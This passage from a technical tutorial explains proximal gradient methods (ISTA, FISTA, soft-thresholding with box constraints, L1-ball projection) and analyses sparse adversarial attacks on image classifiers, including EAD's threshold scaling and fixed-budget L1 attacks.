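The proximal step avoids this because it uses the slope at the new point. Davenport describes it as an implicit gradient step, which for one feature means d = v − ηλz, where v is the value after the gradient step and z is a subgradient of |d| at the new point. At d = 0, z can be any number from −1 to 1, so whenever |v| ≤ ηλ, d = 0 satisfies the equation with z = v/(ηλ). A subgradient step instead uses the slope at the starting point, which is already fixed at +1 or −1. This difference is also why the method is called forward-backward splitting, with the gradient step as the forward part and the proximal step as the backward part.

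### Choosing the step size

Udell shows that, for a convex loss, ISTA converges to a minimiser with any fixed step size between 0 and 2/L, which is 2/3 in the example. With η = 1 and the correct threshold of 1, the first step goes to (2, 0.2) and the next returns to (0, 0), so the search alternates between these two points forever.

L is rarely known for a neural network. Beck and Teboulle give a backtracking rule that starts with a guess for L, takes a trial step and checks whether the quadratic bowl lies above the loss at the new point. If it doesn't, the rule multiplies the guess by a fixed factor and tries again from the same place. In the example, starting from a guess of 1 and doubling it each time, the rule rejects 1 and 2 and accepts 4. Each trial needs another evaluation of the loss but no new gradient. *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting* (2014) warns that the method's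 performance in practice is highly sensitive to choices such as the step size, the starting point and the stopping rule.

### Keeping features in range

The box constraint limits each change to an interval from l to u. For a pixel with original value x0, l = −x0 and u = 1 − x0, so the interval contains zero. The exact proximal step then has to minimise

½(d − v)² + τ|d| subject to l ≤ d ≤ u,

where τ = ηλ. The solution is to apply soft-thresholding and then clip the result to the interval.

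The objective for one feature is strictly convex and, without the limits, has its minimum at s = S_τ(v), so it decreases to the left of s and increases to the right. If s lies in the interval [l, u], it is still the minimizer. If s is above u, the objective decreases across the whole interval, so the minimizer is u. If s is below l, the objective increases across the whole interval, so the minimizer is l. In each case, the minimizer is s clipped to the interval. Since the objective and the constraints both separate across features, applying this rule to each feature solves the full problem.

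The argument works for any interval. If the interval contains zero, clipping also leaves zero entries at zero, so it never adds a feature to the support.

Clipping before thresholding can give the wrong answer. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.9, so it can rise by at most 0.1, and let v = 0.5 and τ = 0.2. Thresholding first gives 0.3, which clipping reduces to the correct change of 0.1. Clipping first gives 0.1, which thresholding reduces to 0, leaving the pixel unchanged. The objective being minimized is 0.1 at the correct change and 0.125 at zero.

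### The elastic net

An elastic-net penalty λ‖δ‖₁ + (μ/2)‖δ‖₂² adds a term ημd to the slope in the one-feature problem. For positive d, the condition becomes d − v + ηλ + ημd = 0, and the solution for either sign is

d = S_ηλ(v)/(1 + ημ).

The squared term shrinks the nonzero changes further but doesn't affect which features the step sets to zero. With a box constraint, the same proof shows that clipping comes last. The penalty in the EAD attack, β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², has μ = 2, so its exact proximal step would be S_ηβ(v)/(1 + 2η), followed by clipping.

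The lecture slides *Proximal gradient methods* treat the elastic net as a single proximal term. One can also count the squared term as part of the smooth loss and apply soft-thresholding for the L1 term alone. The two versions take different paths but have the same stationary points. In the two-feature example with λ = μ = 1, both lead to (0.667, 0), so feature 2 still does not change, and feature 1 changes by a third less than under the L1 penalty alone.

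### Momentum and convergence rates

Let F be the whole penalised objective, F* its lowest value and D the L2 distance from the starting point to a minimiser. For a convex loss and η = 1/L, Beck and Teboulle prove that after k steps ISTA satisfies

F(δₖ) − F* ≤ LD²/(2k).

Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes twice as many steps. Gradient descent has the same guarantee on a smooth convex function, so the kink in the penalty does not worsen the rate. The subgradient method's guaranteed error shrinks only as 1/√k, according to the textbook chapter *The Proximal Gradient Method*.

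Beck and Teboulle's faster version, FISTA, adds momentum. Before each step it moves a little further in the direction of the last change, then takes the gradient and applies the threshold from there:

- y = δₖ + ((tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁)(δₖ − δₖ₋₁);
- δₖ₊₁ = S_ηλ(y − η∇f(y)).

The numbers tₖ start at 1 and follow tₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ²))/2. They make the momentum coefficient rise from 0 at first to 0.28, 0.43 and eventually almost 1. FISTA still computes only one gradient per step, and its guarantee improves to

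F(δₖ) − F* ≤ 2LD²/(k + 1)².

In the two-feature example, L = 3 and D = 1. The bounds guarantee an error of at most 0.001 after 1,500 steps of ISTA or 77 of FISTA, but ISTA reaches it in four. The bounds cover the worst convex loss with the same L and D, whereas this loss curves upwards in every direction. Once feature 2 has dropped out, the error in feature 1 shrinks by a factor of three at each step. Udell shows that convergence by a constant factor per step holds whenever the loss or the penalty is strongly convex. Adding a squared L2 term to the penalty therefore guarantees it for any smooth convex loss.

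FISTA gains little here. After three steps it reaches 0.981 in feature 1, compared with 0.956 for ISTA, but it then overshoots to 1.010. By the fifth step ISTA is closer to the solution, at 0.995 compared with 1.009 for FISTA.

Momentum helps most when the loss is nearly flat in some directions and steep in others. Beck and Teboulle tested ISTA and FISTA on deblurring photographs, a problem with this kind of loss. On the cameraman test image, ISTA reduced the objective to 0.245 in 1,000 steps, while FISTA reduced it to 0.240 in 100. In another test, with no noise and no penalty, FISTA needed 275 steps to match ISTA's accuracy after 10,000.

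The extrapolated point y may not be sparse. In the example, FISTA's second step sets feature 2 to zero, but the next extrapolation continues its earlier decrease and moves it to −0.019. A program should therefore return δ, the output of soft-thresholding, rather than y.

### When the support settles

These rates apply to the objective value, but identifying which features change also requires the perturbations themselves to converge. *The Proximal Gradient Method* proves that they do for ISTA on a convex loss, since no step increases the distance to any minimiser.

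For FISTA, convergence of the iterates remained an open question much longer. According to *A Nesterov-Accelerated Primal-Dual Splitting Algorithm for Convex Nonsmooth Optimization* (2026), Chambolle and Dossal proved convergence for a modified momentum rule in 2015, but the original rule remained unresolved for another decade. Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen (2025) proved convergence for the original rule in *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes*, building on a proof for a continuous-time version that Ernest Ryu had found with help from ChatGPT and posted on X. *The iterates of FISTA converge even under inexact computations and stochastic gradients* (2025) extends the result to gradients with errors.

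If the perturbations converge to δ* with a fixed step size, their support usually stops changing after finitely many steps. If feature i is nonzero in δ*, its value eventually stays close enough to the limit to have the same sign. If feature i is zero in δ* and its derivative there is strictly smaller in size than λ, its value just before thresholding converges to −ηgᵢ, which is strictly inside the threshold. Thresholding therefore sets it to exactly zero at every step from some point on. The same reasoning applies to FISTA, because Boţ and colleagues show that its extrapolated points converge to the same limit.

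The argument requires strict complementarity, the condition that no unchanged feature has a derivative of size exactly λ. In the two-feature example, where λ is 1, the derivative of feature 2 at the solution is −0.2, and the support reaches its final form at the second step. If b is (3, 2) instead, the solution is still (1, 0), but the derivative of feature 2 there is exactly −1. ISTA then gives feature 2 the values 0.333, 0.222, 0.148 and so on, each two-thirds of the one before. These values converge to zero but never reach it, so feature 2 counts as changed at every step.

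Near-ties cause a milder version of the same problem, since a feature with a derivative of 0.999λ can take a long time to drop out. The theorem doesn't provide a way to tell from a single run whether the last removal has happened. A practical check is to continue until the support has stayed the same for many steps and the derivatives of the unchanged features are clearly below λ.

### Non-convex and non-smooth losses

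A neural network's loss is usually not convex in its input, so most of these guarantees no longer apply. *The Proximal Gradient Method* proves some that hold for a smooth non-convex loss if the step size is fixed below 2/L or chosen by a suitable backtracking rule. The objective never rises, and it falls at every step unless the search has reached a stationary point. Every limit point (a point to which the search keeps returning ever more closely) is stationary. The length of a step divided by η measures how far the search is from stationarity, and the smallest value of this measure in the first k steps falls at least as fast as 1/√k.

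The stationary point may still be a poor one, and for a large λ it may be the original input itself. The result also does not rule out several limit points, in which case the support might never settle. If the perturbations do converge, the argument for a settled support still works, because it uses only convergence and a continuous gradient. FISTA's 1/k² bound, however, depends on convexity. On a network, FISTA's momentum may still speed up the search, but it can also raise the objective, so a cautious implementation drops the momentum whenever the objective rises.

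Many networks also violate the smoothness assumption. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 as z crosses zero, and no finite L bounds the change in gradient there. Within a region where no unit switches, the logits are linear, and the local gradient doesn't indicate how close a boundary is. A long step can cross several boundaries and land where the gradient is quite different. Networks with smooth activation functions and a smooth loss such as cross-entropy have a finite L over the box, though it may be very large.

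Hinge-type losses such as the one in the EAD attack add another kink, at the point where the attack has succeeded by the required margin. In the earlier linear model, lowering feature 1 by d reduces the score by 3d, and the label changes once the score has fallen by 1.5. The hinge loss is therefore max(0, 1.5 − 3d), and with λ = 1 the best change is d = 0.5. With η = 0.1, ISTA increases d by 0.2 per step while the loss is positive, to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. Beyond the boundary only the penalty acts, reducing d by 0.1 per step. If the software sets the hinge's slope to 0 at the kink, d then cycles through 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 indefinitely, and the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.7 each time d moves from 0.5 to 0.4.

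Soft-thresholding handles the kink in the penalty exactly, but the gradient step still mishandles the kink in the loss. Smaller steps shrink the cycle but don't remove it. In this example, a search that keeps the best successful input it has visited would return d = 0.5, while one that returns its last input might return d = 0.4, which does not change the label.

### Recent work on shrinkage

ISTA also has the L1 penalty's shrinkage bias. In the two-feature example, it changes feature 1 by 1, while minimising the loss over feature 1 alone changes it by 1.5. Several recent methods are designed to remove this bias within the algorithm instead of by refitting afterwards.

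Cerone and colleagues give each feature its own penalty weight and update the weights after each step by

λ ← (1 − α)λ + k∇f(δ),

where α is a small decay and k sets how strongly the weights respond to the gradient. If α is larger than |k| and the loss is strongly convex, the only resting point has ∇f = 0 and λ = 0. The penalty thus influences the path and then vanishes. This removes the bias, but it presupposes that the loss itself has a sparse minimiser. The example doesn't have one: its gradient is zero only at (1.6, −0.2), so the method's resting point changes both features. A loss over inputs seldom has a sparse minimiser unless the penalty creates one, which makes the method a poor fit for finding sparse perturbations of a network's input.

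Cerone and colleagues also describe why ISTA can be slow when λ is small. On lasso problems, it tends to reduce the loss first, letting the L1 norm grow too large, and then takes many steps to bring the norm back down. For input changes, this would mean altering many features early and restoring most of them later. One remedy they review is to start with a large λ and lower it geometrically.

Other methods replace the L1 penalty, for example with λ(‖δ‖₁ − ‖δ‖₂), which Hu, Wang and Yang (2026) study in *ℓ₁₋₂ Regularization for Sparse Optimization*. This penalty is zero whenever only one feature changes, however large the change, and positive when two or more do. In the two-feature example with λ = 1, the penalized objective has a stationary point at (1.5, 0), where feature 2 stays unchanged and feature 1 is not shrunk. The penalty is not convex, and Hu and colleagues observe that earlier work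 had proved convergence only to stationary points. They prove that two thresholding algorithms come close to the true sparse signal, with an error that depends on the noise. The proof applies to linear measurements that nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector, so it does not cover a network's loss, which lacks this structure.

*ℓ₁² − ηℓ₂² regularization for sparse recovery* (2025) applies the proximal gradient method to a related penalty, using the proximal operator of the squared L1 norm. With this penalty, the method guarantees that the objective never rises and that all limit points are stationary, as it does for an L1 penalty with a smooth non-convex loss. For a smooth network, a non-convex penalty of this kind therefore need not weaken the guarantee, because the loss already rules out a stronger one. Penalising the L0 count itself replaces soft-thresholding with hard-thresholding,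 which leaves every value above a cutoff unshrunk.

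## The elastic-net attack on image classifiers

In 2017, Chen and colleagues used soft-thresholding with momentum to attack image classifiers. Most attacks at the time kept the L2 or L-infinity norm of the perturbation small, and hardly any aimed for a small L1 norm. Their attack, EAD (elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks), became the standard early example of a penalised L1 attack. Its published algorithm differs from the proximal gradient method in one respect, which changes the meaning of its main setting, β.

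### The objective

For an original image x0 and a target class t, EAD looks for the image x = x0 + δ that solves

minimise c · f(x, t) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 in every feature.

The loss f is the targeted loss given earlier, which falls until the target's logit leads every other logit by κ. This loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which is the elastic-net attack with β = 0.

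Until the target's logit leads by κ, the gradient of f is the gradient of the strongest rival's logit minus the gradient of the target's logit. A step in the opposite direction therefore raises the target's logit relative to that rival's. An untargeted version uses the correct class's margin instead.

The earlier linear model with weights 3, 1 and 0.5, whose score had to fall by 1.5, shows the combined effect of the two penalties. The table gives the change that reaches the boundary with the smallest total penalty when the L1 norm has weight λ and the squared L2 norm has weight 1.

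| L1 weight λ | Fall in features 1, 2 and 3 | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.44, 0.15, 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.45, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty on a feature that has moved by d rises at a rate of λ + 2d. When λ is tiny, moving a feature slightly adds almost no penalty, so spreading the change over all three features lowers the total penalty. Few features therefore stay exactly unchanged unless λ is comparable to 2d for the features that move most.

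### Searching for c

If c is too small, the penalties outweigh the loss and the image never reaches the target class. If c is too large, the attack succeeds but the penalties do little to keep the change small. EAD therefore searches for a suitable c separately for each image. Chen and colleagues ran nine rounds of 1,000 iterations each, starting from c = 0.001.

In Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, the search multiplies c by ten after each failed round until a round succeeds. It then tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded, and repeats. If 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 fail and 1 succeeds, the five remaining rounds start at 0.55 and narrow the gap from 0.9 to about 0.03.

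### The inner loop

Each round starts with x and a second image, y, both equal to the original. Iteration k then has four steps:

1. Take a gradient step of size α from y on the smooth part of the objective, c · f + ‖δ‖₂².
2. Set every change of size β or less to zero, shrink the others by β and clip the pixels to the range 0 to 1. The result is the new x.
3. If the network assigns the new x to the target class, keep it as a candidate.
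4. Set y to the new x plus k/(k + 3) times the difference between the new x and the previous one.

This is FISTA with a simpler momentum rule, whose first four coefficients are 0, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5. Shrinking before clipping is the correct order for a box constraint. Only x can become a candidate, so candidates keep their exact zeros despite the extrapolation in step 4.

The search continues after its first success. If κ = 0, the loss is flat once the target class has the highest score, so only the penalties act. Without momentum, each step then multiplies a change d by 1 − 2α and shrinks the result by β. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the values used in most of the experiments, a change of 0.5 becomes 0.489 and a change of 0.01 becomes 0.0088. Ten such steps would return the smaller change to exactly zero.

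Eventually the target class loses its lead and the loss becomes active again, so the search can cross the boundary many times, as in the earlier hinge-loss example. During the search, small changes that aren't needed to produce the target class tend to disappear.

EAD chooses its final image from all the candidate images, not just the last one. The elastic-net rule picks the candidate with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the L1 rule picks the one with the smallest ‖δ‖₁.

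### A threshold without the step size

In the proximal gradient method, the threshold is the step size times the penalty weight, as the lecture post *orf523 ista and fista* (2013) also states. EAD's threshold should therefore be αβ, but step 2 uses β. In their proof of the update, Chen and colleagues omit the step size when they define the proximal step, then apply that step after a gradient step of size α.

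Their paper does not derive the consequence, but it follows from the earlier result that a fixed threshold corresponds to a penalty weight equal to the threshold divided by the step size. With a constant α, any point where EAD's loop comes to rest therefore satisfies the stationarity conditions for

minimise c · f(x, t) + (β/α)‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

With β = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the L1 weight is 0.1, a hundred times the stated value. Under the stated weight, the squared term's gradient would match the L1 term's in size once a feature had changed by 0.0005, about an eighth of a grey level. Under the actual weight, the feature would have to change by 0.05, about thirteen grey levels.

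The step size also decays during a round while the threshold stays constant, so the effective L1 weight grows. Chen and colleagues specify a square-root decay. Torchattacks implements it as α = 0.01 · √(1 − k/I), where I is the number of iterations, and uses β as the shrinkage threshold at every step. The AdverTorch version, *ead.py* (Araujo, 2019), does the same. The table gives the L1 weight implied by each set of values, assuming that the original experiments used this form of decay.

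| Settings | β | Iterations | L1 weight at first step | L1 weight at last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Torchattacks defaults | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Araujo's defaults | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

Because the step size changes, the loop does not solve any single problem. Late in a round, a feature can stay changed only if c times the slope of the loss exceeds a steeply rising weight. More and more features return to their original values, and the last images may well fail. The attack still returns a good example if it saved one earlier.

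Attacks that succeed with the unscaled threshold are still valid, because the network's prediction and the size of the perturbation are both measured on the final image. But the missing scaling makes β hard to interpret, since two libraries running "EAD" with default settings can differ tenfold in their effective L1 weight at the first step. A corrected implementation would use αβ as the threshold and need β = 0.1 to start from the same weight as the original.

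The elastic-net decision rule, by contrast, uses the stated β. On the MNIST digits with β = 0.001, the L1 term is under 0.5% of the typical score, so the rule comes close to picking the candidate with the smallest L2 norm.

### What raising β does

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified test images from MNIST, 1,000 from CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. All the attacks were targeted. The results below are for their "average case", in which the target is a randomly chosen wrong class.

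They also tested whether the FISTA loop was necessary. Carlini and Wagner had avoided the box constraint by writing each pixel as x = (1 + tanh w)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising w with Adam. The table compares the two methods on MNIST, using the elastic-net rule for EAD.

| β | EAD: L1 | EAD: L2 | EAD: L-infinity | Tanh: L1 | Tanh: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 | 22.46 | 1.972 |
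| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.951 | 0.521 | 23.11 | 2.013 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 | 22.42 | 1.977 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 | 22.27 | 2.026 |

Both methods succeeded on essentially every image. As β rises from 0 to 0.01, the L1 norm of EAD's changes falls by 40%, while their L2 norm rises by 23% and the largest single change grows from about half the brightness range to 85% of it. The three-feature example showed the same tradeoff, with a smaller total change but larger changes in the features that moved.

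These figures also support the derivation of the effective weight. Going from β = 0 to β = 0.01 lowered the L1 norm by about 9.1 and raised the squared L2 norm by about 1.9 (estimated by squaring the average L2 norms). At the stated weight of 0.01, the lower L1 norm subtracts only 0.09 from the penalty, so the total rises by about 1.8. At the effective weight of at least 1, it subtracts at least 9.1, so the total falls.

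Changing β has little effect on the tanh version. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the inefficiency of subgradient methods, and report the same insensitivity with AdaGrad, RMSProp and plain gradient descent. Subgradient steps do have trouble settling at zero, but the tanh substitution adds another difficulty. A pixel changes at a rate of 2x(1 − x) as w changes, and this rate approaches zero as the pixel nears black or white. Soft-thresholding can't be used here because it gives the exact step for |δ|, but not for an absolute value with a tanh inside it.

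But at equal β, the two methods apply different L1 penalties. The tanh version minimises the objective as written, so β = 0.01 gives it an L1 weight of 0.01. EAD starts with the same weight when β = 0.0001. With these settings, EAD lowers the L1 norm by 7% on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1% and 15% for the tanh version. EAD still does better, though its weight also grows during each round, and the gap is far smaller than at equal β. The experiments did not include the tanh version with weights of 0.1 or more, so they don't show how it would respond to the penalty that EAD applied.

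A larger β does not always reduce the L1 norm of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 rule, the average norm fell to 5.15 at β = 0.005, then rose to 6.57 at β = 0.05. The paper attributes the rise to excessive shrinking and thresholding. At β = 0.05, every iteration shrinks each change by about thirteen grey levels, so a feature that needs a small adjustment may never leave its original value.

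### Comparison with other attacks

For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues set β = 0.001. On ImageNet they attacked Inception-v3, a widely used photograph classifier, with these average-case results:

| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 100% | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| Iterative fast gradient, L1 version | 77% | 526.4 | 1.609 | 0.054 |
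| EAD, elastic-net rule | 100% | 69.47 | 1.563 | 0.238 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 100% | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

With the L1 rule, EAD's perturbations have less than a fifth of the L1 norm of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, but more than twice the L2 norm and about ten times the largest change. Each attack does best on the norm it was built to reduce, so the table doesn't show which is better overall. It does show that a network's resistance to small L2 changes is a poor predictor of its resistance to small L1 changes.

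The other L1 attack, the iterative fast gradient method, was a weak baseline. It takes ten steps of equal L1 length, each in the direction of the gradient, so it changes every feature with a nonzero derivative. The dual-norm calculation showed that the most effective step of a given L1 length changes only the feature with the largest derivative. EAD's reductions in L1 norm relative to this method (47% on MNIST, 53% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on ImageNet under the elastic-net rule) are therefore partly due to the weakness of the baseline.

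None of these tables includes the number of pixels changed, but the L1 and L2 norms together give a lower bound on the number of colour values changed. A perturbation that changes n values has an L1 norm of at most √n times its L2 norm, so n is at least (L1/L2)². For a perturbation with the average norms, this bound is 655 values in the last row and about 108,000 in the Carlini–Wagner row. EAD's changes are probably much sparser, though their true count could be several times higher than 655.

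### Transfer to a distilled network

An attack transfers if the examples it finds on one network also fool another. Chen and colleagues tested transfer to a network protected by defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the class probabilities from an earlier copy instead of hard labels. They computed each example on an undefended MNIST network and then gave it to the distilled one.

With κ = 0, where examples only just cross the boundary, about 1% of those from either attack transferred to the distilled network. Success rose with κ, reaching nearly 99% for EAD at κ = 50 and peaking at nearly 88% for the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 40. For the hardest target class of each image, the best rates were 87% for EAD and 30.5% for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

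EAD's best result used larger perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack's, with an average L2 norm of 5.76 compared with 4.98. Comparing the attacks at the same κ is fairer. At κ = 40, EAD with the elastic-net rule transferred 95.2% of the time and the Carlini–Wagner attack 87.4%, and EAD's perturbations were smaller in both L1 and L2 norm. At κ = 20, the Carlini–Wagner attack transferred more often, at 44.4% compared with 37% for EAD, although EAD again changed the images less.

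*EAD: Elastic-Net Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Examples* attributes the better transfer to the shrinking and thresholding step. But part of the gap may come from how well each optimiser handles a large κ. The paper notes that a very large κ can prevent the optimiser from finding an example that minimises the loss, and the Carlini–Wagner success rate starts to fall at a lower κ than EAD's. At κ = 50, EAD's largest pixel change also averaged 0.98, almost the full distance from black to white, so it's less clear that every altered digit should keep its original label.

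They also made 9,000 adversarial examples with each attack from 1,000 MNIST training images, then retrained the network with these added. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but they needed larger changes to the images. The average L1 norm of EAD's changes under the L1 rule rose from 14.11 to 17.04 after training on EAD's own examples, and to 15.49 after training on the Carlini–Wagner ones.

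### Later comparisons

Researchers later used EAD to test several defences and reused its algorithm for contrastive explanations, according to IBM's *EAD Attack*, the code repository that accompanied the paper. The repository has been read-only since July 2024.

As a way of finding the fewest features to change, EAD has fallen well behind. Cinà and colleagues ran it with default settings against σ-zero, their attack on the L0 count, and allowed both to change each colour value separately. These are the median numbers of changed values:

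| Model under attack | EAD | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against L2 and L-infinity attacks | 49 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained with extra data | 90 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 800 | 32 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-18 | 460 | 5 |

EAD eventually fooled every model on every image, so the difference is in how many values it changed. It also needed more computation, about 5,700 forward and backward passes per image on the second model compared with 2,000 for σ-zero. The comparison counts changed values, which σ-zero was designed to minimise and EAD was not, and a larger β or the L1 decision rule might have lowered EAD's counts. Even so, EAD's default output is a poor guide to how few values an attacker has to change, given the gap of 460 to 5.

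EAD also has many competitors at finding changes with a low L1 norm, which need not be few in number. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, tests 21 L1 implementations on CIFAR-10. No attack of any type got a perfect score for finding the smallest perturbations, so *AttackBench* suggests combining several. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) had already used a fixed-budget attack to show that earlier studies overestimated robustness to L1 perturbations.

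## Attacks with a fixed L1 budget

EAD has to search for a suitable c for each image, but an attack with a fixed budget ε does not. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) prefer a budget for explanations too in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, because ε limits how much the image may change, while λ has no direct interpretation.

### When a penalty and a budget agree

Let V(ε) be the lowest value of f that any perturbation with an L1 norm of at most ε can reach. One direction of the correspondence between the penalised and fixed-budget problems holds for every f. If δ minimises f + λ‖δ‖₁, no perturbation of equal or smaller norm can have a lower f, because it would also have a lower penalised objective. So δ also solves the budget problem with ε = ‖δ‖₁, and its value of f is V(ε).

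The other half, finding a λ for a given ε, depends on convexity. If f is convex, V is convex too, because averaging two perturbations gives one whose norm and loss are no larger than the averages of the original two. For any ε > 0, there is then a line that touches the graph of V at ε and never goes above it. If its slope is −λ, the sum V(ε′) + λε′ is lowest at ε′ = ε, so the budget's solution also minimises the penalised objective. This λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the loss would fall if the budget grew. In the earlier two-feature example, only feature 1 changes for budgets up to 1.4, and the matching weight is λ = 3 − 2ε, so budgets of 0.5 and 1 correspond to λ = 2 and λ = 1.

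One penalty weight λ can match many budgets. With the hinge loss max(0, 1.5 − 3d) and λ = 3, every change d from 0 to 0.5 minimises the penalised loss, so a solver could return any value in that range. A budget of 0.2 gives only d = 0.2.

Without convexity, V can rise above the straight line between two of its points, as in the first section's example of a limit that no λ could match. This can happen even with a linear classifier. Untargeted attacks often maximise cross-entropy, which means minimising the log-probability of the correct class, a concave function of the logits. Suppose a two-class model has a logit gap of 1.5 − 3d, where the change d can range from 0 to 1. A concave function plus a linear penalty is lowest at one end of the range, so the penalised attack gives d = 1 for λ below 1.5 and d = 0 for λ above it. A budget of 0.6 gives d = 0.6, which no λ can produce. A targeted attack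 that minimises the cross-entropy of the wanted class would have a convex objective for the same model, but not for a deep network.

### Projecting onto the L1 ball

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual fixed-budget method, alternates a gradient step with a projection, which moves the result to the nearest allowed point. For the L1 ball, the projection of v minimises ½‖δ − v‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε. This problem is convex, so some multiplier τ turns it into the penalised problem that soft-thresholding solves. The projection is therefore S_τ(v), and only τ remains to be found. *Accelerated Projected Gradient Method for Linear Inverse Problems with Sparsity Constraints* (2007) gives the rule: τ is zero if v is already within the budget, and otherwise it is the number that satisfies

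Σ max(|vᵢ| − τ, 0) = ε.

Sorting the entries by absolute value is enough to find τ. If the k largest entries stay nonzero, τ is the sum of their absolute values minus ε, divided by k. For v = (3, −2, 1) and ε = 3, keeping one entry nonzero gives τ = 0, which would leave the other two nonzero as well. Keeping two gives τ = (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which reduces the third to zero. The projection is therefore (2, −1, 0), as in a worked example in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*.

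ISTA applies its threshold at every step, but projection onto the L1 ball applies one only when a step exceeds the budget. An attack that takes small, dense gradient steps from the original image can therefore change every feature until it reaches the edge of the ball.

### The steepest step inside the box

The best L1 step for a linear function moves only the feature with the largest derivative, as the dual-norm calculation showed. Croce and Hein point out that this calculation ignores the box constraint, under which no pixel value can move by more than 1. Their budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 12, so changing one value cannot use all of it.

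Let zᵢ be how far feature i can move within [0, 1] in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, which is 1 − xᵢ if the feature should go up and xᵢ if it should go down. The steepest step inside both the L1 ball and the box changes features in decreasing order of the absolute value of the loss's derivative. Each feature moves by its full zᵢ, except the last, which moves by whatever is left of the budget ε. With the features numbered in this order, the number that move is the smallest k for which z₁ + … + z_k ≥ ε.

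If the original values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so are the rooms. The step moves more than m features exactly when the first m rooms add up to less than ε. Summing the probabilities of these events gives the expected number of moved features, for ε up to (d − 1)/2, where d is the number of features:

E‖δ‖₀ = ⌊ε + 1⌋ + Σₘ Σₖ (−1)ᵏ (ε − k)ᵐ⁻¹ / (k! (m − 1 − k)!) ≥ (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2,

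where m runs from ⌊ε⌋ + 2 to d and k from 0 to ⌊ε⌋. The first term counts the features that the step always needs, since no room exceeds 1. The double sum comes from the distribution of a sum of uniform variables. The lower bound uses the symmetry of that distribution: m rooms average m/2 in total, so they fall short of ε at least half the time while m ≤ 2ε.

With ε = 1 and many features, the formula gives e, about 2.7. With ε = 12, the bound is 18.5 and the exact value is about 24.7, slightly above 2ε, as expected when each feature has half a unit of room on average. Pixel values in real images are not uniformly distributed. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are black or white, so a pixel usually has either no room or a full unit, and a budget of 12 would move about 12 pixels.

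### Clipping after the projection wastes budget

Earlier L1 versions of PGD projected onto the ball and then clipped the result to the box. In this example the budget is 0.8 and all three features should rise.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| Room to rise | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Change after the gradient step | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
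| Projected onto the ball | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Projected, then clipped | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Projected onto ball and box together | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The projection onto the L1 ball uses a threshold of 0.4 and allots 0.6 of the budget to feature 1, which can use only 0.2. Clipping discards the other 0.4, so half of the budget goes unused. The exact projection lowers the threshold to 0.1 and gives the spare budget to features 2 and 3.

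With a penalty, thresholding and then clipping was exact because the threshold was fixed in advance. With a budget, the exact projection has the same form, but the threshold has to allow for the clipping:

Σ max(0, min(|vᵢ| − τ, zᵢ)) = ε,

where zᵢ is the room in the direction of vᵢ. If the sum is already at most ε when τ = 0, clipping alone is enough. Otherwise the left side again falls in straight pieces as τ rises, with bends at |vᵢ| and |vᵢ| − zᵢ, so a sort of 2d numbers finds τ. Croce and Hein show that this takes time of order d log d, the same as projecting onto the ball alone.

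They also prove that project-and-clip never ends further from the original image in L1 norm than the exact projection does. In their simulations with random images, project-and-clip landed well inside the ball when the step had moved fewer than about 50 features, while the exact projection stayed on the surface. The older attacks therefore had difficulty reaching parts of the allowed region. Adding the exact projection to those attacks improved them slightly in almost every test.

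### From SLIDE to l1-APGD

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, had already found that plain PGD is inefficient with an L1 budget because it moves only one feature per step and so needs too many steps. Each step of their attack, SLIDE (sparse L1 descent), moves the features with the largest derivatives, a fixed share of the total, by the same amount and then projects the result back into the L1 budget. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests, the share was 1%, or 31 of the 3,072 values. Each step had an L1 length of 3.06, so each of the 31 values moved by about 0.1.

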